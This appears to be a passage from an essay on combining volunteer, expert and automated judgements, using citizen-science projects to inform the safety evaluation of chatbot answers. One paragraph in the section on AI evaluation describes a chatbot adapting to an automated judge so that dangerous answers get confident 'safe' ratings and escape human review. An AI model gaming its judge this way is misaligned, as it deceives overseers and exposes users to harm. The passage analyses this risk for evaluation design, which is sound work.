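Projects can also save effort by changing what volunteers see. In *Help Me to Help You* (Wright, Fortson and colleagues, 2019), a neural network sorted unlabelled supernova images into clusters of similar ones. A volunteer would then see 25 images from one cluster at a time. If 23 were artefacts and two were real, one click could label the whole group and two more could mark the exceptions, so three clicks would replace 25.

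The first round of clustering cut the effort to 30% of what the standard approach required. The network then learned from the labels and formed purer groups, and the next batch took about 18% of the standard effort. After that single round, the network classified images by itself about as accurately as one volunteer.

However, volunteers labelled the images one at a time, and the researchers calculated how many clicks the grouped screen would have saved. They assumed that people would be just as accurate when viewing 25 images at once. That may be optimistic, since it is easy to overlook one odd image among 24 that look alike. The saving could shrink if volunteers had to slow down to avoid this, and missing an exception would matter most where exceptions are rare and important.

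Other projects use a model's output to assist volunteers. Zooniverse's *Galaxy Zoo: Clump Scout II* asked them to check and, if necessary, correct a model's predictions of where a galaxy has bright clumps. A biology project in *Online citizen science with the Zooniverse for analysis of biological volumetric data* showed volunteers cell images in which a model had already outlined one structure, to give them context for their own task. Correcting a prediction is probably faster than starting from nothing, but it brings back the anchoring problem from the previous section. A wrong outline is also easier to notice than a clump the model missed.

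### Players who found the rules

Volunteers in galaxy and supernova projects choose a category, while players of EteRNA, an online game, design RNA molecules. RNA is a chain made from four kinds of base, and their order determines how the chain folds. Each puzzle shows a target shape, and the player looks for a sequence that would fold into it. Laboratory experiments test designs, and players seem to adapt their strategies to the results.

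Lee and colleagues reported in 2014 that players had outperformed existing algorithms at discovering design rules. The researchers then built a program, EteRNABot, around five of the players' rules, but the players' designs were still better than the program's. In 2019, Koodli and colleagues trained a neural network, EternaBrain, to imitate the moves of expert players. It correctly predicted the player's choice of base 51% of the time and where the player would place it 34% of the time. Random guessing among four bases would be right about 25% of the time, so expert play follows patterns that a machine can partly learn.

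Predicting a player's next move is easier than solving the puzzle, so the 2019 result doesn't show that the network had caught up with the players. A comparison from 2014 also doesn't show that people would beat a current model. The more lasting lesson is that people supplied rules nobody had written down, which a program could then apply to new puzzles. Volunteers have much less opportunity to do this when they sort images by a fixed question.

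### Finding things nobody was looking for

In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying galaxy images for Galaxy Zoo when she noticed a strange smudge that none of the project's answer choices described. It was a cloud of gas lit by a quasar that had since faded, now known as Hanny's Voorwerp, or "Hanny's object".

Beck and colleagues' system could easily have missed a find like this. Before measuring a galaxy, their software replaced the light of other objects in the picture with background noise to keep them from distorting the measurements. It would probably have removed a glowing cloud beside the galaxy too. If the galaxy itself looked ordinary, the classifier could then have retired it with high confidence.

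Early retirement reduces the chance that someone reports an oddity, even in galaxies that people see. Suppose 2% of viewers would notice an oddity and report it. With 44 viewers, there is a 59% chance that at least one does. With nine viewers, the median under early retirement, the chance is 17%, and if the classifier retires the galaxy before anyone sees it, the chance is zero. Most of the 44 votes were redundant for answering the original question, but they still made it more likely that someone would report the oddity. *Citizen Science in the Natural Sciences* likewise argues that having many observers makes detecting a rare event more likely.

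Instructions can also narrow what people notice. *The training–discovery paradox* (Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) examined 206 discoveries by contributors to Zooniverse and two wildlife-recording platforms, eBird and iNaturalist. Of the 151 discoveries by contributors who had learned explicit rules, 19 fell outside the project's stated aims, compared with 25 of the 45 by contributors with no training.

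This comparison is weaker than it looks because the totals for untrained contributors are identical to those for the two wildlife platforms, and the totals for trained contributors to those for Zooniverse. The difference may exist only because people outdoors come across more surprises than people sorting images on a screen. The comparison also seems to count Hanny's Voorwerp, the paper's opening example of what training can hide, as a find by a trained volunteer.

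An eye-tracking experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because the researchers chose each participant's training. People who had learned explicit rules looked 34% less often at features irrelevant to the classification. A classifier with only two output categories is narrower still, because it cannot label an image as belonging to neither.

Trouille, Lintott and Fortson (2019), in *Citizen science frontiers*, discuss this conflict between efficiency and unplanned discovery, and warn that design choices can also put volunteers off. One response is to make finding unusual images a separate task. In Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful, described in *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes* (Mantha, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), volunteers inspected about 200,000 images that an anomaly detector had processed. The volunteers were better than the detector at dismissing boring anomalies such as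 image artefacts. They agreed with one another less often about rare or complicated objects than about common ones, so Mantha and colleagues advise against discarding images that only a few people pick out, as a majority vote would.

Projects can also allow for categories that nobody has defined yet. Wright and colleagues sorted the supernova images into ten clusters, although volunteers had only two labels, partly so that new subtypes could emerge. In Gravity Spy, which classifies noise in gravitational-wave detectors, volunteers have proposed new classes with the help of clustering software. Neither design helps with images that the system has already hidden from everyone because the classifier's label was treated as final. To cover those, a project would have to keep showing people a random share of them.

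### What carries over to AI evaluation

Retiring items early should work wherever several people judge the same item. If the first three raters of a chatbot answer have good records and all call it harmless, a fourth rating is more useful on an answer they disagreed about. Early retirement would save less work in medical evaluations, though. Draelos and colleagues had only one physician rate the answers to each question, whereas the median galaxy needed nine volunteer votes.

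Averaging also looks promising if the two judges make mistakes on different items. Volunteers in Supernova Hunters judged the pictures themselves rather than correcting the network's existing scores. Physicians and an automated judge could also rate answers separately, and the company could then test whether the average finds more of the dangerous ones. The size of the gain with supernovae is a poor guide to the gain with medical advice, because a language model may share more of the raters' errors than a network trained on telescope images does.

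The biggest difference between Galaxy Zoo and chatbot evaluation is that a chatbot can adapt to the classifier. If a developer trains a chatbot to score well with an automated judge, it may learn to give answers that share whatever features of safe answers the judge rewards. Some of these answers will be dangerous, but the judge will rate them safe with high confidence, so a system that sends only uncertain cases to people would not send them for review. In Galaxy Zoo, high confidence usually means that a galaxy is easy to classify, but it may be a much less reliable sign of an easy case once a chatbot has adapted to the judge.

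Classifiers can fail on new data even when nothing adapts. Wright and colleagues had earlier built a classifier for a different survey with the same telescope, and it did poorly on the new survey, partly because the new images contained a greater variety of artefacts. A new chatbot can differ from its predecessor at least as much as one sky survey differs from another, so an evaluator should measure the judge's errors again for each new chatbot.

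Categories of harm are also less stable than galaxy shapes. Galaxy shapes have some ambiguity, as the featureless disks showed, and most disagreements between early retirement and the full vote concerned galaxies on which volunteers had split almost evenly. But whether a galaxy has a disk doesn't depend on who is looking, and a spectrum can settle whether a spot is a supernova. Whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous can depend on the patient who reads it, as with the user profiles in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Evaluators who revise their definition of harm also have to revisit old labels, including those on answers the system retired as easy.

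## Measuring contributors' skill and assigning tasks by it

Beck and colleagues' system and the most accurate version of the supernova vote both gave more weight to volunteers with better records, so both depended on knowing how good each volunteer was. Skill here means accuracy on a particular kind of item. A pharmacist may judge 95% of answers about drug doses correctly but only 65% of answers about newborns, and her average of 80% would be a poor estimate of her accuracy on either.

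People can easily mistake effort, or something else that is simpler to measure, for skill. A careful rater who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same mistake over 1,000 items. Credentials can mislead too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English did worse than local students. Agreement with the majority can be measured without correct answers, but the majority can be wrong. Most Galaxy Zoo volunteers apparently took some featureless disks for smooth galaxies, so a volunteer who recognised the disks would have looked unreliable by this measure.

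Even a correct accuracy figure can hide what matters. A confusion matrix gives more detail by showing how often a rater uses each label for each true class. Here is one for an imaginary physician:

| True class | She says "dangerous" | She says "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 90% | 10% |
| Safe | 20% | 80% |

If 8% of answers are dangerous, she is right 81% of the time. A judge that calls every answer safe is right 92% of the time, even though it catches none of the dangerous ones.

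### Gold items

The direct way to fill in such a matrix is to mix gold-labeled items into the ordinary work. Raters shouldn't be able to tell which items are gold, or they may take more care with those.

Gold items are expensive, and measuring one person takes many of them. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%. The problem is worse for rare classes. If 8% of answers are dangerous, 100 randomly chosen gold items will include only about eight dangerous ones, so an evaluator who wants to know what a rater misses has to deliberately add more dangerous answers.

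### Inferring skill from disagreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that needs no gold labels. They were interested in patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows who is right. The method estimates the true labels and the raters' confusion matrices together:

1. Guess each item's label from the votes. If three of four raters call an answer dangerous, start with a 75% probability that it is.
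2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and work out each rater's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probabilities for each item, so that votes from reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem again. For each possible label, it multiplies the label's frequency by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if that label were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

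Suppose 8% of answers are dangerous. Rater A recognises 90% of dangerous answers, raters B and C recognise only 50%, and all three wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If A calls an answer dangerous and the other two call it safe, a majority vote passes it. But given the raters' accuracy, the answer has a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify another look.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single answer. The information comes from how often raters agree. Take yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally common and each rater is equally likely to err in either direction. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, then

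2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%, then Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%. (They could also be *wrong* 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the method has to assume that raters generally do better than chance.)

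If Ben and Cal are replaced with two copies of one automated judge that is right 70% of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ann on 66% of items. The same equations then estimate the judge's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 66%, although she is the most accurate of the three. Even a small set of gold items would reveal this error, so using disagreement to supplement gold labels is safer than using it to replace them.

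### Weighting the votes

Once the evaluator has estimates of skill, there is a simple rule for combining yes-or-no votes. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

using natural logarithms, and the side with the larger total wins. This is Bayes' theorem written as a sum. It is the best possible rule if errors are independent and symmetric, and if the two classes are equally common.

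A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five such raters together get 2.03, so the better rater outweighs all five even when they are unanimous. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

In this example, the better rater has only a 54% chance of being right when all five others disagree with her. That is still above half, so the five can never change the decision, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, the same as she is alone. Giving all six people equal votes, with a coin toss for ties, would lower that to 77%. The five votes still help the evaluator judge how far to trust her answer. If all five agree with her, the chance that she is right rises to almost 99%.

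The formula can also produce extreme weights when raters have answered only a few gold items. A rater who gets five out of five right has a measured accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which changes the score to six out of seven and the weight to 1.79.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a team runs an automated judge six times, the judge is right 60% of the time, and all six runs always give the same verdict. The formula gives the six runs a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outvote the physician who is right 90% of the time. Because the runs always agree, they should count as one vote with a weight of 0.41. When the judge and the physician disagree, the physician is right 86% of the time.

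People's errors overlap too. If the crowd raters in the study by Jain and colleagues had made independent errors, a majority vote of just three average raters would have been right on about 84% of sentences. The actual majority vote was right on 80.6%, which suggests that the raters often misjudged the same sentences.

A rater who makes one kind of error more often than the other needs a different weight for each verdict. For example, a cautious physician might recognise 99% of dangerous answers but also flag 19% of safe ones. If safe and dangerous answers are equally common, she is right 90% of the time. Her "safe" should get a weight of 4.39, because she almost never says it about a dangerous answer, while her "dangerous" should get only 1.65. Five raters who are each right 60% of the time could together outvote her when she says "dangerous" but not when she says "safe".

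When one class is rare, the sum has to start at the log odds of that class. If 8% of answers are dangerous, it starts at −2.44. A single "dangerous" verdict from a rater who is right 90% of the time on both classes raises it to −0.24, which means a 44% chance that the answer is dangerous, so the weighted vote would call it safe. An evaluator who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm should flag the answer anyway, because the formula treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

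### Levels in Gravity Spy

Gravity Spy, the project on noise in gravitational-wave detectors, uses volunteers' skill to decide which glitches they see as well as how much their votes count. Glitches are short bursts of noise, which volunteers sort by their shape on a plot of frequency against time. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gravity Spy* that a neural network first gives each glitch a probability of belonging to each known class. Beginners get the glitches with a high probability for one class, and advanced volunteers get those that don't clearly fit any class.

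At Level 1, a volunteer chooses between two distinctive classes, "blip" and "whistle", or "none of the above". In the early version of the project, the later levels had six, ten and twenty options. Mixed in with the ordinary glitches are "gold" ones already classified by experts, and volunteers learn whether they agreed with the experts. Those who agree often enough unlock the next level. The system combines the network's probabilities with the volunteers' votes, which it interprets using each volunteer's confusion matrix, and retires a glitch when the combined score is high enough. If volunteers can't settle on a class, the glitch moves up a level.

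The project originally planned to promote volunteers for agreeing with the network's most confident labels, which would have required fewer gold items. Zevin and colleagues report that this worked badly because the network mislabeled certain glitches with high confidence. A volunteer who labeled one of these correctly would have lost credit. In the design described in *Gravity Spy* (2016), the gold items came from the network's training set, so success on them may be a poor guide to how a volunteer handles glitches unlike anything the network has learned.

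In *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training*, Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues (2019) tested the levels in a randomised experiment and analysed data from 386 new volunteers. One group went through the levels, while the other started with the full list of classes.

| | Levels | Full list at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 246 | 140 |
| Classified nothing | 10% | 30% |
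| Average classifications among the rest | 228 | 121 |
| Accuracy on gold items, all levels | 90% | 54% |
| Accuracy on gold items, full list only | 56% | 46% |

The headline figures of 90% and 54% are hardly comparable, because choosing from three options is much easier than choosing from twenty. Jackson and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the full list, where the gap shrinks to ten points. The paper's running text also gives different headline figures, 95% and 60%.

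Even that comparison is biased in favour of the levels, because volunteers in the levels group had to do well to reach the full list, whereas everyone in the other group started there. Only 30 of the 222 active volunteers in the levels group reached it, and only 15 of those saw gold items there. The ten-point difference could come from better training or just from filtering out weaker volunteers.

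The evidence on participation is stronger, although the system didn't record people who quit during the tutorial, which was longer for the group without levels. Jackson and colleagues reasonably argue that the longer tutorial would have left that group with its more motivated members, so the unrecorded dropouts can't explain why the group did less.

Levels can also do little for volunteers who leave almost immediately. Zevin and colleagues report an average of 235 classifications per volunteer but a median of two, so half the volunteers leave before the project can learn anything useful about their individual skill. The best estimate of their skill is the average for newcomers.

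In *Knowledge Tracing to Model Learning in Online Citizen Science Projects* (2019), Crowston, Østerlund and colleagues again used the network's labels to learn about volunteers, but allowed for the network being wrong. In their model, agreeing with a label that is 98% likely to be right is stronger evidence of skill than agreeing with one that is 60% likely to be right. Replaying the project's records, they found that the model would have promoted volunteers to Level 2 after about 5 classifications, compared with 34 under the actual system.

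Their data show why the allowance matters. Over about 1.3 million classifications, the network was right 95% of the time and volunteers 93%. When the two disagreed, the volunteer was right in nearly four cases out of ten, so counting every disagreement as the volunteer's error would have been very unfair. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 75% of the time, so a volunteer who makes the same mistakes as the network looks more skilled than she is.

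Volunteers' accuracy stayed between 88% and 96% regardless of the network's confidence. Crowston and colleagues take this as a sign that people and the network use different information in the images. If so, the network's confidence is a poor predictor of which glitches people find hard. But the project was already sending low-confidence glitches to its more advanced volunteers, so accuracy could also have stayed level because the assignment was working. The records can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that gave beginners a random mix of glitches could.

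### Estimating skill from what people report

Birdwatchers on eBird submit lists of the species they saw or heard. Nobody knows which birds were really there, so the birdwatchers' skill can't be scored against gold labels. *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling, Johnston and colleagues, 2015) instead estimates skill from how quickly each person's list grows. Its model adjusts for factors such as season, habitat, time of day and distance walked. It then predicts how many species each observer would report on the same imaginary one-hour, one-kilometre walk starting at 7 a.m. on 1 September.

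The scores look sensible. Everyone the researchers knew to be an expert scored in the top quarter. Observers in the top and bottom quarters reported conspicuous birds such as blue jays at similar rates, and differed most on birds that are hard to identify or that people mainly find by ear. Kelling and colleagues also built 120 models of where particular species occur, and adding the observer's score improved 93% of them on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. *Effectiveness of protected areas in conserving tropical forest birds* later used an adapted version of the score to account for differences between observers.

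However, the score measures how many birds people miss, and it counts every species they report as correct. Someone who wrongly reported three extra species on every walk would score higher. eBird relies on automatic filters and more than 900 expert reviewers to catch false reports. The score may also partly measure where people go, since some of the species that separated the groups live in specific habitats that keen birders seek out.

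Red-teaming has the same difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of a chatbot's faults. An evaluator could score red-teamers by how many distinct faults they find per hour on comparable systems. As with eBird, someone would have to check the reports first, or the score would reward people for submitting weak ones.

### Weighting raters against experts

Keshavan, Yeatman and Rokem (2019), in *Combining Citizen Science and Deep Learning to Amplify Expertise in Neuroimaging*, wanted to expand a small set of expert labels on whether brain scans were clear enough to use. Four experts created gold labels for 200 scans. Users of a web app then swiped to pass or fail single slices from 722 scans, with about 19 ratings per slice. A classifier trained on slices from the gold-labeled scans learned how much to rely on each user.

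They scored the result by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good slice gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. A plain average of the ratings reached 0.95 and the weighted version 0.97, so weighting cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5% to 3%. The classifier generally gave more weight to users who rated more slices, but it gave little to some who rated many and were unreliable.

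The gain is real but small, like the gain from weighting volunteers in Supernova Hunters. With 19 ratings per slice, individual mistakes already tend to cancel out. Weighting could matter more in a medical evaluation, where each answer may get only two or three ratings, but having so few ratings also leaves the evaluator with less data for estimating the weights.

The conditions were also favourable. The gold set contained only scans that experts had passed or failed with high confidence, so the result is weak evidence about borderline ones. Most of the users were neuroscientists, because the researchers had advertised the app to their own contacts on Twitter. The analysis included only the 65 of 261 users who had rated the most gold slices. The app withheld a point from anyone who rated against a clear majority, which could have taught users to guess what others would say. An evaluation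 that relies on independent votes should not reward people for agreeing with the majority.

### An automated judge as another rater

The same calculation can include an automated judge as another rater with its own confusion matrix. The judge in the 1,000-answer example catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. An answer it flags has a 58% chance of being dangerous, and an answer it passes has a 1.8% chance.

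Suppose a physician who is right about 90% of dangerous answers and 90% of safe ones then reads the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If both call an answer dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 93%. If she calls it dangerous and the judge called it safe, the chance is 14%, because dangerous answers are rare and she raises false alarms on a tenth of the safe ones. A 14% chance of serious harm is still a good reason to ask a second physician.

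Treating the judge this way means we don't have to decide in general whether to trust people or machines. But the judge's matrix needs the same scrutiny as a person's, and it needs to be measured separately for each kind of answer and each new chatbot.

### Assigning scarce experts

The best rater for an item often doesn't have time to rate it. Matching items to domain experts therefore means deciding where each expert's limited hours will do the most good. Suppose a paediatrician has time for 100 of these 300 answers, and an automated judge will rate the others:

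| Kind of answer | Number | Paediatrician's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newborns | 100 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Standard doses | 100 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| Vague symptoms | 100 | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

Giving her the standard doses, where she is most accurate, yields only 226 correct verdicts in total. Giving her the vague symptoms, where the judge is weakest, also yields 226. Giving her the newborns yields 247. Giving her 100 answers at random yields about 233, more than either of the first two assignments.

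Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this. When each contributor must take a fixed share of the items, the best policy gives each item to whoever has the highest value of

expected accuracy on that item − price of the contributor's time

Each contributor's penalty is measured in points of accuracy and rises until they have no more work than their share. In the table, if the judge's penalty is zero, the paediatrician gets all the newborn cases and no others when her penalty is between 4 and 25 points.

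In practice nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimates them as it assigns tasks, and becomes less likely to choose a contributor who has recently had more than their share. They tested it on pairs of language models, pairs of classifiers, and a neural network paired with one human annotator. It made fewer errors than random assignment in every test, whatever share each contributor had. It did not always beat the better contributor working alone, because fixed shares can require it to give tasks to the weaker one.

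Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat. More importantly, the algorithm is given the right answer immediately after each verdict. Evaluators of medical advice seldom get such feedback, so they would have to estimate accuracy from items with known answers or from second opinions, which would make learning slower and less certain.

A company also has to sort items by topic before matching them to experts. If it used a classifier as accurate as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, nearly one in five answers could go to the wrong specialist.

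### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that each item has one right label. That assumption is reasonable for a glitch or a maximum dose, but much less reasonable for whether a joke is demeaning or how much risk a chatbot should let an adult take. On such questions, a rater who disagrees with the others may simply have different values.

Weighting raters by skill can further reduce the influence of those in the minority. Suppose ten people rate 100 jokes, 20 of which are about a religious minority. Two raters belong to that minority and find those 20 demeaning, while the other eight find them harmless. Everyone agrees about the remaining 80. Dawid and Skene's method would settle on "harmless" for the 20 and conclude that the two are right only 80% of the time, which gives each a log-odds weight of 1.39. If each of the others has an estimated accuracy of 98%, each gets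 3.89. On those 20 jokes, the two would lose an unweighted vote by four to one, but they lose the weighted vote by about eleven to one.

Measuring skill separately for each kind of item usually helps, but here it makes the problem much worse. The two raters never match the consensus on jokes about their own religion, so the formula gives their votes on those jokes a negative weight. When they call such a joke demeaning, the formula counts their votes as evidence that it is harmless.

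Gold labels don't solve the problem if they reflect the experts' own values. Keshavan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers differ on which brain scans are good enough, so their weights favour users who share the four experts' standards. Their estimate of how fast grey matter shrinks with age ranged from 2.6 to 5.3 cubic centimetres a year, depending on how strictly they excluded poor scans.

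No statistic can reliably distinguish disagreements over values from those caused by mistakes. If a rater gives different answers to the same item on different days, carelessness or an ambiguous question is more likely to be the cause. If the disagreement is stable and follows people's background, a difference in values becomes more likely, but people with the same background can also share a false belief. The most useful test is to give the raters the relevant facts and ask again. A rater who called a dose safe for a child, then changes her mind on learning that the child weighs twelve kilos, had made a mistake. If two raters agree on the dose, the weight and the probability of harm but still disagree about whether the chatbot should have answered, more facts are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

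Evaluators can often separate the factual part of a question from the value judgement. "How likely is this advice to injure the patient?" has a right answer, so it makes sense to weight raters by skill. "Is that risk acceptable?" does not have one in the same sense, so it is better to report how opinions divide and among whom. Someone still has to set the policy and decide whose opinions to seek. Not every stable opinion deserves equal influence, since a rater may sincerely believe that insulting a minority does no harm. But the people running the evaluation should decide openly how much influence each opinion gets and explain why, instead of leaving it to a formula that labels the dissenters inaccurate. They also need to keep every individual vote, because nobody can recover a minority view from the combined labels alone.

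## Sending uncertain cases to human raters

Routing decides separately for each answer, keeping an automated judge's label when the judge's confidence is above a threshold and using a person's label otherwise. Assigning answers to experts by topic, in contrast, treats every answer on a topic alike. With a routing threshold of 70%, the judge's "safe" label stands if its confidence is 95%, but an answer it labels "safe" with 64% confidence goes to a physician. A higher threshold gives the physician more chances to correct the judge but takes more of her time.

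### Weighing the person's errors against the machine's

Suppose a wrong label costs L dollars and a person's time costs c dollars per item. On a particular item, the machine is right with probability m and the person with probability h. Keeping the machine's label costs (1 − m) × L on average, while sending the item to the person costs (1 − h) × L + c. Sending it is cheaper when

(h − m) × L > c

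Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when there is no penalty for asking a person, the system should send an item to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. They add that the analysis can easily include a penalty for asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same two-part penalty, with one part for the expert's errors and a fixed amount for each query.

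If a wrong label costs $50 and the paediatrician from the previous section costs $5 per answer, her review is worth paying for only when she is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the judge. On newborns she is right 95% of the time and the judge 70%, so her review saves an average of $12.50 in errors per answer. On vague symptoms she is right 62% of the time and the judge 58%, so it saves only $2, less than her time costs. If the judge's confidence matches its accuracy, a 60% threshold would send her the answers about vague symptoms and leave those about newborns to the judge, when the reverse would be better. Low confidence means that the judge may well be wrong, but a person may find the same item just as hard.

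Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give a medical example of this. A system that detects melanoma is unsure about tumours without pigment, so a threshold would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, patients are better off with the system's uncertain verdict. They also prove that a plain threshold is enough when the person's expected error is the same on every item. In the formula above, the threshold is then h − c/L. A physician who is right on 90% of every kind of answer, at the same costs, should get every answer on which the judge's confidence is below 80%.

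In the formula, every wrong label costs the same, which is a poor assumption for safety verdicts. Suppose missing a dangerous answer costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $50. Suppose also that a physician correctly labels 90% of dangerous answers and 90% of safe ones, and that her errors are independent of the judge's.

| Judge's verdict | Cost of keeping it | Cost of sending it to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
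| "Safe", 97% confidence | $150 | $25 |
| "Dangerous", 60% confidence | $20 | $307 |

Sending her the second verdict is risky because she would wrongly clear a tenth of the dangerous answers. So the company should send her the verdict with 97% confidence and keep the one with 60%, although a single threshold would send the 60% verdict and keep the other.

### Learning where people go wrong

The rule needs an estimate of h for each item. Learning to defer gets one from past items that have both the right label and the person's label. Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, with a second neural network playing the human decision-maker. In one test they made this network unreliable for one group, such as younger defendants, by flipping 30% of its predictions for that group. The system learned to send it fewer cases from that group and more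 from the other. The best versions were more accurate than either the model or the simulated decision-maker alone, even though the model was the more accurate of the two overall. The test shows that the method can find a clear weakness, but real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow such a tidy pattern.

Mozannar and Sontag train a single classifier in which "defer" is one more possible label. For each training item, the quantity to minimise is

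loss = −log P(correct label) − r × log P(defer)

where r is 1 if the person labelled the item correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards the classifier for knowing the answer, and the second rewards it for deferring on items the person gets right. In use, the system takes whichever output has the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this gives the decision rule for the case in which asking is free.

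A simpler method trains one model to label items and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compares the two models' confidence. This also leads to the right rule in principle, but the labelling model may use its limited capacity on items the person would have handled anyway, and training two models takes more data. Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and horses. They simulated an average annotator by drawing from about 50 real crowd labels per photograph.

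| | Accuracy | Share of photographs sent to the annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Comparing confidence | 95.1% | 21% |
| Learning to defer | 96.3% | 48% |

Comparing confidence cut human labelling by four-fifths but was no more accurate than the annotator alone. Learning to defer was more accurate than either the annotator or the model alone, but it used more than twice as many human labels as comparing confidence. The experiment did not account for the cost of those labels, and if they were expensive enough, comparing confidence would be the better choice.

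Evaluators usually use an existing large language model as the judge rather than training their own, so they can't make it focus on the items people find hard. They can still estimate h from gold items by measuring people's accuracy separately for each kind of answer, as in the previous section.

Routing can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Its false alarm rate differed by 23 percentage points between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. For the simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When the system routed tweets by comparing confidence, the gap in the final labels was 45 points. A team that wants to know how routing treats different groups therefore has to measure errors in the final labels, because it can't work them out from the separate records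 of its judge and raters.

### What routing gained on 1,918 sentences

Most of those experiments simulated the person, but Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used real raters and a simple confidence threshold. The sentences they had rated came from replies that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained to search the web and check facts. In the first round, 475 crowd workers rated the sentences without help. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote counted as the human label.

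The system kept the AI's label if its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human label otherwise. The second row of this table is arithmetic from the paper's figures:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People's accuracy also fell on the low-confidence sentences, but by 11 points, compared with 32 for the AI. Routing works here because of that difference. The routed labels were right on 89.3% of sentences, better than the AI or the people alone, and the improvement over the AI was statistically significant.

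The gain is easy to rebuild:

gain = share of items routed × people's advantage on those items

The system sent 14.6% of the sentences to people, who were 10.8 points more accurate on them. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences, which is the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%.

At that round's average pace, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences takes about 60 hours, compared with about 420 for the whole set. So each extra correct label took about two hours of rating, and probably more, since hard sentences tend to take longer. That seems like a lot of time for a routine quality score, but not for a gold set that a team will use for years.

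Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so some of the gain may be luck. Routing also beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gain. The paper gives two figures for the human majority vote, 80.6% and, in an appendix, 84.7%. Using the higher one would raise the people's figure in the second row to 87.0%, still below the AI's. In a later round, after the raters had more practice, routing at the same threshold reached 90.3%. But that round used the same sentences, so nobody has yet tested this threshold on new ones.

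### The errors that never reach a person

The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to human raters. The AI's confidence was above 0.62 on the other 125, so the system accepted them without human review.

This limits how accurate the final labels can be. If the raters had been right about all 280 sentences, the labels would still have contained 125 errors, for an accuracy of about 93.5%. This figure isn't in the paper but follows from its numbers. More than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences that weren't sent to the raters. In later experiments, Jain and colleagues improved the raters' accuracy by showing them evidence the AI had found, but such help cannot raise the limit.

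Raising the threshold would send some of the 125 to people, along with many sentences the AI had labelled correctly. People were about 10 points less accurate than the AI on the sentences above the threshold, so sending all of them would lower overall accuracy. To exceed the ceiling, the team needs a confidence measure that is low on more of the AI's mistakes, or raters who are more accurate than the AI on a larger share of the sentences.

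Assuming that reviewers are always right overstates the benefit of sending them uncertain cases. Under that assumption, routing these 280 sentences to reviewers would have added 5.8 points, more than three times the real gain.

Several papers on routing nevertheless assume that human raters are always right. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair that checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. The system sends each photograph to a cheap model, the same model with extra reasoning, or a person. The paper reports 82.8% accuracy with 21.7% of photographs going to people, and it counts every one of those as correct. This implies that the automated labels were right for 78% of the remaining photographs. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would fall to 80.6%.

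### Trying another machine first

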